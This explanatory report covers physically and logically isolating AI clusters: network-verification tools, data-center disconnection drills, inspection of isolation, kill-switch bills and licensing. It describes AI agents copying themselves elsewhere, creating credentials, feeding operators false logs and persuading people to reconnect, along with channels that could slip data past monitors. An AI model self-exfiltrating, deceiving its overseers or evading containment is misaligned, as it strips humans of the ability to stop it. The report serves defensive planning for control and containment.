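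Suppose headers at the example cluster had only four bits. The first two give the destination: 00 for the servers, 01 for the storage, 10 for the sister site and 11 for the internet. The last two give the kind of traffic: 00 for a ping, 01 for a name lookup, 10 for a web request and 11 for a remote login. The border routers share an emergency access list that should drop everything, but an older rule above the drop rule permits xx01. Someone added it last year so that software could look up names.

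| Point on the route | What the device does | Headers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a server | Nothing yet | xxxx |
| Internal switch | Sends outside destinations to a border router | 1xxx |
| Access list | Permits xx01 and drops the rest | 1x01 |
| Port to a carrier | Takes packets for the internet | 1101 |
| Port to the private link | Takes packets for the sister site | 1001 |

Two of the 16 possible headers get out, and both are name lookups. Testing with pings alone would have missed this, because a ping to the internet has the header 1100, which doesn't match the old rule. Once an administrator deletes that rule, no headers get past the access list, which proves that these settings block every packet from the servers. Staff then need to repeat the software's calculation inward from each outside port, since different rules may apply to incoming packets.

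Real devices also rewrite headers, for example by replacing a private address with a public one. The software can run each function backward to find what a server would have had to send, and trace a problem to a line in the configuration.

Kazemian and colleagues tried the method on Stanford University's main network, which had 16 routers, ten switches, more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. A laptop took 151 seconds to build the model and 13 seconds to check what could pass between two of the routers, one serving student dormitories and the other the computer science department. The result matched the restrictions the administrator had intended. Network managers also told the researchers that many old access rules survive because nobody dares to remove them, so a forgotten rule like the one in the example could easily last for years.

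Their software works from snapshots, so it can miss a path that opens and closes between two of them. *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) addresses how to check a network as it changes.

Batfish, a tool that many large companies use, can check network settings before anyone applies them. It reads the configuration files, simulates how the routers would exchange routes, and works out where each packet would go. It then tests a requirement such as "no packet from A reaches B" and can show a packet that breaks it. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that it can analyze networks of thousands of devices within minutes. The paper that introduced the tool, *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, describes many violations in the networks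 of two large universities, whose staff confirmed most of them as configuration errors.

A cluster's owner could test the emergency access list months before needing it. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes a query that compares two versions of a network and shows how the reachable destinations differ. Running it with and without the emergency settings would show staff what those settings cut off.

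Full isolation is also an unusually clear requirement to test, because no machine on either side may reach any machine on the other. By contrast, Brown and colleagues found that an instruction such as "A should reach B" can mean that every machine in A should reach every machine in B, or only that some machines in A should reach some in B.

Batfish's weak point is that its model may not match the real routers. Brown and colleagues traced most of its errors to router behavior that manufacturers don't document, such as how a router handles a reference to an undefined routing policy. Since 2019 they have tested unusual settings on emulated routers, which has greatly reduced the errors but doesn't guarantee a match.

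With either method, the proof covers only the devices and settings in the model. If the model leaves out a modem, the proof doesn't rule out a path through it. If an intruder changes a router after staff have copied its settings, the proof applies only to the old settings. These tools give very strong evidence that the recorded configuration forbids outside traffic, which is useful because people make mistakes in long lists of rules, but they can't establish that no path exists.

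### Drills that disconnect a data center

Meta has published the fullest accounts of deliberately disconnecting data centers. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes quarterly "storm" tests at the company, then called Facebook. Staff move users' requests to other sites, stop traffic between internal services, stop copying data in or out, and then isolate the data center with network access lists. The lists are an administrative control, so a storm doesn't test whether anybody can find and unplug the right cables.

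A full region in these drills has five or six data center buildings and up to 150 megawatts of servers, about nine times as much as the example cluster (Meta, 2023). Meta has also run tests that disconnect two regions at once. *Lights Out, Systems On* (Meta, 2026) describes more recent drills that also cut the power.

| Drill | What staff do | Problem that came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Drain test | Move traffic away from a data center, several times a week | The first ones took more than ten hours because of unknown dependencies |
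| Storm | Also stop internal traffic and isolate the site with access lists | Published accounts give few details of individual failures |
| Power storm | Isolate a region, then shut down its servers in order | The software managing the shutdown obeyed its own signal and stopped too early |
| Instant power loss | Cut power to a whole region without preparing it | Services needed one another in order to start |

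Meta's instant power cuts included large regions that run AI work, but they tested the loss of electricity, and an isolated cluster still has power. The most useful lesson for a cluster is the order of the tests. Staff started with new regions that weren't yet in production and copies of production regions, then moved to the newest and smallest production regions, and finally to the large ones. The owner of a new AI cluster could similarly do the first full disconnection before the cluster has any work to lose.

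Reconnecting needs practice too. In one drain test that Veeraraghavan and colleagues describe, staff restored web traffic more than five hours before a service it relied on, and errors continued until they restored that service as well. After a real network failure, a storage system began catching up at over ten times its normal rate and saturated the network, delaying other services.

The results of a successful drill also go out of date. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta's misplaced coordination service had slipped in despite tools for tracking dependencies. When a software bug stopped the service, engineers also lost the scheduler they would normally have used to undo the faulty change.

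On November 18, 2021, the file-storage company Dropbox tested its disaster readiness by unplugging the fiber to three buildings in San Jose, one by one. It left them disconnected for 30 minutes without affecting customers. Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022) describe the test in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*. The team first planned to direct traffic away from the routers, but decided that unplugging the fiber would better imitate a disaster. Staff photographed the wiring and kept spare parts at hand.

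In the earlier rehearsal in Dallas, Dropbox unplugged only one of its two buildings, assuming they were roughly equivalent. The service began to fail because programs in the connected building relied on servers in the unplugged one, and the team stopped the test after about four minutes. A few weeks later, the team moved the work off those local services and unplugged both buildings, and the test succeeded.

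This supports the Directorate's warning about testing only some of the vital systems. An AI cluster's operator should likewise disconnect the servers, storage, management network and cooling controls together at least once, because an operator who disconnects them on separate days could miss a link between two of them.

The Meta and Dropbox drills tested whether the rest of the company could run without a site, but a cluster's operator needs to know whether the site can run on its own and whether any traffic can still get out. None of these accounts describes a drill in which an AI cluster stayed on while staff searched for remaining paths to outside networks.

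Because of that difference, a cluster's operator should keep the isolation alarms on during the drill. Dropbox turned off its alerts and automatic repairs beforehand, which made sense because it expected thousands of machines to vanish from its monitoring. Partway through, a manager could plug one cable into a harmless test network without telling the team, and time how long they take to notice.

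### When the checker doesn't trust the operator

The checks described so far are for operators who want to find any remaining path to outside networks. A government checking a rival's promise can't assume the operator wants this. The operator may have hidden a link on purpose and may show inspectors false records.

Most work on this problem addresses the harder task of detecting whether a data center is secretly training or running AI models that an agreement forbids. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. In 2025, a large report by Baker and colleagues included taps on network cables among its layers of verification, and another large report by Harack and colleagues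 proposed "digital perimeters" around a cluster's traffic.

Checking isolation should be easier in one respect, because inspectors need to see the cluster's boundary but don't need to know what the cluster is computing. The table shows the proposals adapted to this narrower job, and those adaptations are inferences.

| What inspectors need to see | How often | Likely objection | Possible answer |
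|---|---|---|---|
| Every cable entry, and the roof | At the start and on each visit | It reveals the site's weak points | Keep the drawings in a safe on site |
| Seals and cameras at the isolation points | Continuously, with visits to check the seals | Cameras may record equipment or staff | Aim the cameras only at the entries |
| Traffic on retained links | Continuously | It contains secrets | Give inspectors only fingerprints of the data |
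| Cabinets for cooling, power and doors | All at the start, then a random sample | Inspectors could plant a device | The operator's staff open them while inspectors watch |
| Drives and papers that leave the building | Continuously | Searches are intrusive | Use one exit, with guards from both sides |

Visits alone would not be enough to catch brief connections. Suppose that inspectors arrive unannounced once a week and can see at once whether a link is connected. If the operator connects it for an hour each day, the inspectors have about an 89% chance of catching it within a year. If the operator connects it only once, for ten minutes, the chance falls to about 0.1%. In those ten minutes, a link running at 100 gigabits per second could send out 7.5 terabytes. Seals help because they let inspectors see whether anyone has opened a connection since the last visit, even if nobody is using it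 now.

Continuous monitoring has precedents in nuclear oversight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's increasing use of round-the-clock surveillance and the two resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator keeps at each site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring by itself.

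*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer to the secrecy objection. It describes a device, which has not yet been built, that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside. The device would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the data passing through and send inspectors only the hashes. A passive splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fiber, would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Each side could then check the device without trusting the other's processors.

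Later, the inspectors could pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the data behind them. A secure facility would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. The chance of catching at least one false record follows the same formula as the chance that a site has at least one hidden link.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false. They have only about a 0.3% chance of finding a single false record among a million, and that record could contain a stolen password. If the cluster sends out only a small volume of logs, the facility could check every record.

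Some data could still leak through the device. A language model's answers can vary slightly when someone repeats the calculation, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send a terabyte in under three days. An isolated cluster wouldn't have this channel because it doesn't send answers to customers. But its monitoring link carries temperatures, fan speeds and exact times, which nobody can recalculate afterward. Cankaya and colleagues leave the limits on such data to rules, so an agreement would need to cap how much of it may leave.

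The design assumes that the device is on the only path out. Cankaya and colleagues say that somebody has to monitor the site physically to ensure this, and they leave that problem to others. They list radio, heat and signals sent over power lines as possible channels, and an operator who owns the building has plenty of time to prepare one. The hashes are evidence only about traffic on the known links, so people must still search the site to check that no other path exists.

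The operator may refuse to let inspectors in at all to protect its secrets. It could reasonably fear that they will learn its chip layout, or that one of them is a spy. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, assesses only their technical feasibility and deliberately sets aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Some disputes have practical solutions. If neither side trusts the other's light meter, inspectors could bring two identical ones and let the operator choose which to take apart and which to use. Access to the server rooms is harder to agree on, because a hidden radio could be anywhere in them and they are also where the operator has most to hide.

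If the two sides can't agree, the remaining option is to turn the cluster off. The draft treaty would require this wherever other methods can't give enough assurance, and inspectors or another approved method would continually confirm that the cluster stayed off. A drop of 16 megawatts is much easier to confirm from outside than the absence of a modem, but the operator would no longer be able to use the machines.

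## When to disconnect, and who could order it

During an incident, an operator can disconnect the cluster, turn off its power, or stop only the AI model by ending the programs that run or train it and leaving the servers and their connections alone. For two governments that can't agree on how to check the cluster's isolation, turning it off is a last resort.

| | Disconnect | Turn off the power | Stop only the model |
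|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Traffic over the links that staff cut | All computing on the machines that lose power | The model's own programs |
| What continues | Every program inside, and traffic on retained or hidden links | Copies and programs elsewhere | Intruders' sessions, other programs and all network traffic |
| Evidence lost | Little, unless a program inside destroys it | Everything in memory | The model's working memory |
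| What it depends on | Knowing every link | Reaching every power source, including batteries and generators | Software that an intruder or agent may control |
| How to undo it | Reconnect the cables | Restart the racks in groups and reload a checkpoint | Restart the job from a checkpoint |

The best argument for disconnecting first is that it leaves the other options open. An operator can still cut the power later, whereas cutting it first permanently loses the contents of memory. Disconnection also leaves staff in control of working machines, which they can inspect, reconfigure or shut down one at a time.

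Lost training work is a weaker argument. If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden power cut loses half an hour of training on average, or about 2,300 GPU-hours on the 4,608 GPUs of NVIDIA's reference design. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that work is worth about $7,000.

Disconnection leaves whatever caused the alarm running. It could delete logs, damage checkpoints or take over more servers while staff look for remaining links. The shift leader should therefore set a deadline at the start, after which the racks lose power unless staff have contained the problem. The racks should lose power immediately if a program is endangering people or equipment in the building, or if data is still leaving and nobody can find the link.

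Stopping only the model makes sense when the problem is its answers, such as dangerous advice to users, and nothing suggests that the model or an intruder controls the servers.

### Three cases

If a thief is copying model weights out of the cluster, disconnection is the best response. Stopping the model doesn't help, because the thief is copying files from storage. Cutting power to the storage or the routers stops the copying, but it destroys evidence of how the thief got in. At 10 gigabits per second, copying one terabyte takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds, so disconnecting after five minutes limits the loss to 375 gigabytes. The thief probably can't run the model with only that part, but may have taken the rest earlier, so investigators still need the old traffic records.

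An agent that acts through outside accounts is harder to stop. If a model in the cluster has rented servers from a cloud provider, disconnecting the cluster stops it from sending them new commands, but the programs it has already started there keep running, and its passwords and access tokens still work. The companies that host the agent's accounts have to close them, and they need a list of those accounts to do so.

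The only complete list may be in the memory of the server where the agent is running, which is a strong reason not to turn that server off. If staff still trust its operating system, they can suspend the agent's programs, which halts them without erasing their memory, and then copy the server's memory. Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit link takes about 4.4 hours, and copies from all 576 servers in the reference design would fill more than a petabyte of storage, so investigators should start with the servers that ran the agent.

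Disconnection is least effective against a system with copies at other sites. Semafor, reporting on a proposed kill switch law, noted that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet. An operator can disconnect all its own sites at once, which at least stops the copies there from exchanging instructions, but it can't stop a copy running on somebody else's machines this way.

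Cutting power or stopping the model is no better in this case, because a stored copy survives both. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a hostile system may leave dormant copies on other devices and restart from them when people relax the restrictions. Every site therefore has to stay cut off until staff have searched it, even if it has been quiet for days.

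### How sure the operator should be

Operators will usually have to decide before they know what is happening. A rough rule is to disconnect if

p × f × L > C

where p is the chance that the threat is real, L is the loss it would cause, f is the share of that loss that disconnection would prevent, and C is the cost of disconnecting.

At $3 per GPU-hour, the reference design's GPUs would earn about $330,000 a day. If a theft of the weights would cost the owner $100 million and disconnecting would prevent all of that loss, disconnecting for a day is worthwhile when the chance of a real theft is above about 0.33%. If the cluster serves customers and a day's outage costs $5 million, the threshold rises to 5%. If disconnecting would prevent only a tenth of the loss because copies of the weights exist elsewhere, both thresholds are ten times higher.

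The inputs are guesses, and nobody will work them out during an overnight incident. But an owner can do it in advance and use the result to list in the plan which alarms justify disconnecting the cluster. The list should be long for an internal training cluster.

### Brown University's ladder

The decision to disconnect may not stay with the operator. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law, and that if companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts.

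The report arranges the possible responses in six escalating steps, with cutting the power last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily, or revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
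| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and colocation operators | Many private parties control the paths, and the legal powers are doubtful |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

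Network disconnection appears on the second and fifth rungs. On the second, a developer or cloud provider chooses to disconnect, as OpenAI did for one research environment in July. On the fifth, the authorities compel disconnection by several parties, including the carriers, the exchanges where networks meet, and the colocation operator, which rents data center space to several customers.

Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for compelling disconnection as "ill-suited, untested, or both". An order would also have to reach many parties, because different companies own the paths and one missed path can be enough for the agent to stay connected. To cut off the example cluster from outside, officials would need action from the companies behind the carrier circuits, the private link and the gateway's connection. They would also need the mobile carrier that serves the cooling plant's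 modem, but nobody would know to call it. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of acting within the hour, the chance that all five would do so is 59%.

Someone inside the building can cut all of those links without calling a carrier. Prepared isolation points would therefore let one team do much of the fifth rung's work, but they don't help if the operator refuses or takes orders from an impostor. A court order could overcome a refusal, but Colgan and colleagues point out that it would take time.

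The report's evidence against relying on a grid cut is that on-site backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Two events are too few to show how often this happens or how long the power would last. But backup power is meant to keep the machines on, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects a grid cut to work. The backup generators may also power the border routers, in which case the cluster would stay online after losing grid power.

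Colgan and colleagues worry mainly about incidents less severe than a civilizational emergency, since in such an emergency officials might ignore legal obstacles. Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines in a colocation data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

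Disconnection looks more useful than a grid cut in this example. The landlord could disconnect the firm's cabinets without cutting off other tenants, and the machines would still hold any record of the agent's credentials. The landlord would need a contract or order allowing this, and the firm would have to be on its own circuits.

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They note that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that disconnecting hardware probably won't stop an agent that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order. They also point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the clusters that produce new models.

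### How wide a cut to make

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published a shorter analysis, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), on November 12. It sorts interventions by level, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organization with technical control of the switch. This organization may not be the model's developer.

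An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. It could block one internet address or cut the connections among many on the network, or turn off anything from a single chip to the whole site in a building. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that address filtering or limits on access might be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model, while stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures together. Broader measures cause more collateral damage, so officials should look for the least disruptive combination that would end the incident.

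That advice is sound if someone knows where the incident is coming from. Feldgoise and colleagues list the source of the incident among the things an order has to specify, along with who owns the switch, how to contact them and how to verify the result. While weights are being stolen, taking time to find the narrowest cut may do more harm than a few hours of unnecessary isolation. An operator can cut broadly first and later restore the connections that weren't involved.

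Gruetzemacher's framework, from May 2026, covers more extreme events, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the response into containment, which stops the incident from continuing, and threat neutralization, which removes the cause before containment is lifted so that the incident doesn't resume.

The measures come in three severity classes and differ by type of incident:

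| Class | Against a hostile AI system | Against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More monitoring, targeted isolation, use of other AI systems as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying access to computers | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing networks nationally |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power | Shutdowns across several countries |

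Isolating one cluster seems to belong in class 0 because it is a targeted measure. Class 1 measures would affect whole networks and people with no connection to the incident.

For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher favors automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset, like the trading halts on stock markets. A hostile system adapts, so the response to it needs deliberate, authorized steps that can escalate. For a cluster, this supports cutting the external links automatically and having a human decide on anything harsher. The framework doesn't cover how to detect and confirm an incident, which is probably where an operator would lose the most time.

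### What lawmakers have proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Department of Homeland Security to write rules for large AI companies. A company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The bill covers a system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

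If the department finds that a serious incident has occurred, it could order the company to take any of those actions. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating data) and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this by audit, on-site inspection or other means. The company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating these emergency provisions.

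The bill doesn't explicitly mention network isolation or data center operators. A cloud company that sells access to a leading model could meet the definition, but a landlord that only rents out space and power would not. An order "may include" the listed actions, which seems to allow disconnection too.

In the Brown report's example, the bill would probably cover no one who could act. The mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent, the landlord doesn't operate the agent, and the developer doesn't control it. The department could widen the definitions, which the bill requires it to update every year.

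Two other provisions could limit the bill's use in an emergency. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the department might not know about a theft until long after it ended. The bill also excludes events during structured testing. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an internal security test, and lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion would cover a repeat. The sponsors' draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that incident.

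The bill, H.R. 9917, comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu said in August that hacks by AI agents had made the bill urgent (Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It was still in committee in late November.

Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S.5417, and legislation introduced by Representative Tom Kean among proposals to require kill switches. Neither had become law when CSET published its analysis, which doesn't cover how either would treat data center operators or network isolation. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

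California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the order directed a state agency to gather experts and recommend changes to the law within two months. One idea was a kill switch for the most advanced models, tested regularly by an independent organization, but the order doesn't oblige any company to build one.

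The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that companies should have verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations came out on November 18. The state could order a shutdown when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), which also reports a proposal to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

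The governor's summaries of the order and the recommendations cover AI companies and their models. Neither summary lists a duty for data center operators or mentions network isolation, although a containment protocol could include isolation. The recommendations are not yet law. California's legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

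Proposals to require a shutdown capability predate this year's incidents. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The state's next attempt, SB 53, took what a California Assembly analysis called a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that Newsom's September order revived part of the bill he had vetoed.

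Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The House bill and the California summaries support this criticism. An official with legal power to order a cluster offline would still need someone at the site who knows which cables to disconnect.

### What a license could require

A government license to run a large cluster could fill that gap by requiring the operator to prepare in advance. The conditions in the table are inferences from the engineering evidence and don't come from any bill.

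| Condition | What it could specify | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Link inventory | Every outside link, its owner, its speed and the place to cut it, including suppliers' equipment | Search the building for links that aren't on the list |
| Isolation points | A labeled point for each link, which staff can cut by hand without stopping the cooling | Pick links at random and watch staff find them |
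| Time limit | A configuration block within one minute of the decision, and a physical cut within 15 | Time an unannounced drill |
| Retained management access | A workstation inside the building, and a short list of any links that stay open | Unplug the outside links and try each management task |
| Drills | A full disconnection before the cluster starts work, then every year and after major changes | Attend, and compare the results with the log |
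| Outside verification | Inspections by an organization that the operator doesn't choose | The regulator assigns the inspectors |

The time limit for disconnecting should depend on how fast data can leave. If a physical cut takes T seconds and the owner can tolerate losing D bytes, the total outgoing speed should be no more than 8D / T bits per second. For a loss of 100 gigabytes, a tenth of a one-terabyte model, a site that needs 15 minutes to disconnect would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about 0.9 gigabits per second. A site with a disconnect switch that works in 10 seconds could allow 80 gigabits per second. A license could let the operator choose between a slower connection and a faster switch. T is measured from the decision to cut, so the loss will be larger if nobody notices the theft at first.

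The license would also have to define a cluster. California's SB 1047 defined one as a set of machines joined by data center networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that capacity would take 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, more than twice as many as in NVIDIA's reference design. This threshold may suit training sites, but it would miss many smaller sites where an agent could run. Lowering it would cover more of them and give inspectors many more sites to visit.

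Finding good inspectors may be difficult. California has passed a law, SB 813, to set up independent organizations that assess AI models, but people who test models don't necessarily know how to trace a fiber or search a pump cabinet. A cluster inspection would need network and building engineers too. Letting companies choose their own auditors also creates a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The state's advisers suggested that officials might assign the auditors instead, which would also suit cluster inspections.

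### Objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for a training cluster. If an annual drill stopped all work for a full day, it would cost the reference design's owner 1/365 of a year's rental income, or about $330,000 on the earlier assumption. A job at a single site could often keep running through the drill, so the real cost should be lower. The objection is stronger for a cluster that serves the public, because its owner needs spare capacity elsewhere or must accept an outage. That owner could do the full drill before opening and later test one part of the site at a time, though partial tests may miss dependencies.

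Disconnecting a cluster could harm other customers more than the owner. For example, a hospital might use software that runs on the same cluster as a misbehaving agent. The House bill would require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and rules for moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A license could also require separate isolation points for each customer, so that staff can disconnect one without the others. This works only if the customers don't share switches or storage. Where they do, critical services should have a tested alternative at another site, because nobody should delay stopping a theft to warn customers.

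A government might also misuse the power to disconnect clusters to punish a company or silence a service, and a mistaken order could do similar damage. Under the House bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week, at a cost of about $2.3 million for the reference design's GPUs alone. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Orders would be fairer if they expired after a few days unless a judge renewed them, since the operator can preserve the evidence in that time.

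It is safer for officials to give disconnection orders to staff than to have a remote switch. A switch would save time, but it would add an outside connection to every licensed cluster, and anyone who broke into the control system could turn them all off together. Criminals or a hostile state might forge an order, but staff can check it by calling back on a number they already have, then disconnect the cluster by hand. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown. It might also persuade them to reconnect, which is another reason to require several people's approval for reconnecting.

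The hardest objection to answer is that isolation can give false assurance. A regulator who hears that a cluster is isolated may stop worrying about copies elsewhere, or about an agent still running inside. The license can also give false assurance. The example cluster's operator would have filed an inventory of six links in good faith, and an inspector who checked only those six would have passed the cluster with the modem still connected. The regulator should therefore check the inventory against an independent search. It should not punish an operator who finds and reports a missing link, because that would give staff who find an old modem a reason to leave it off the list.
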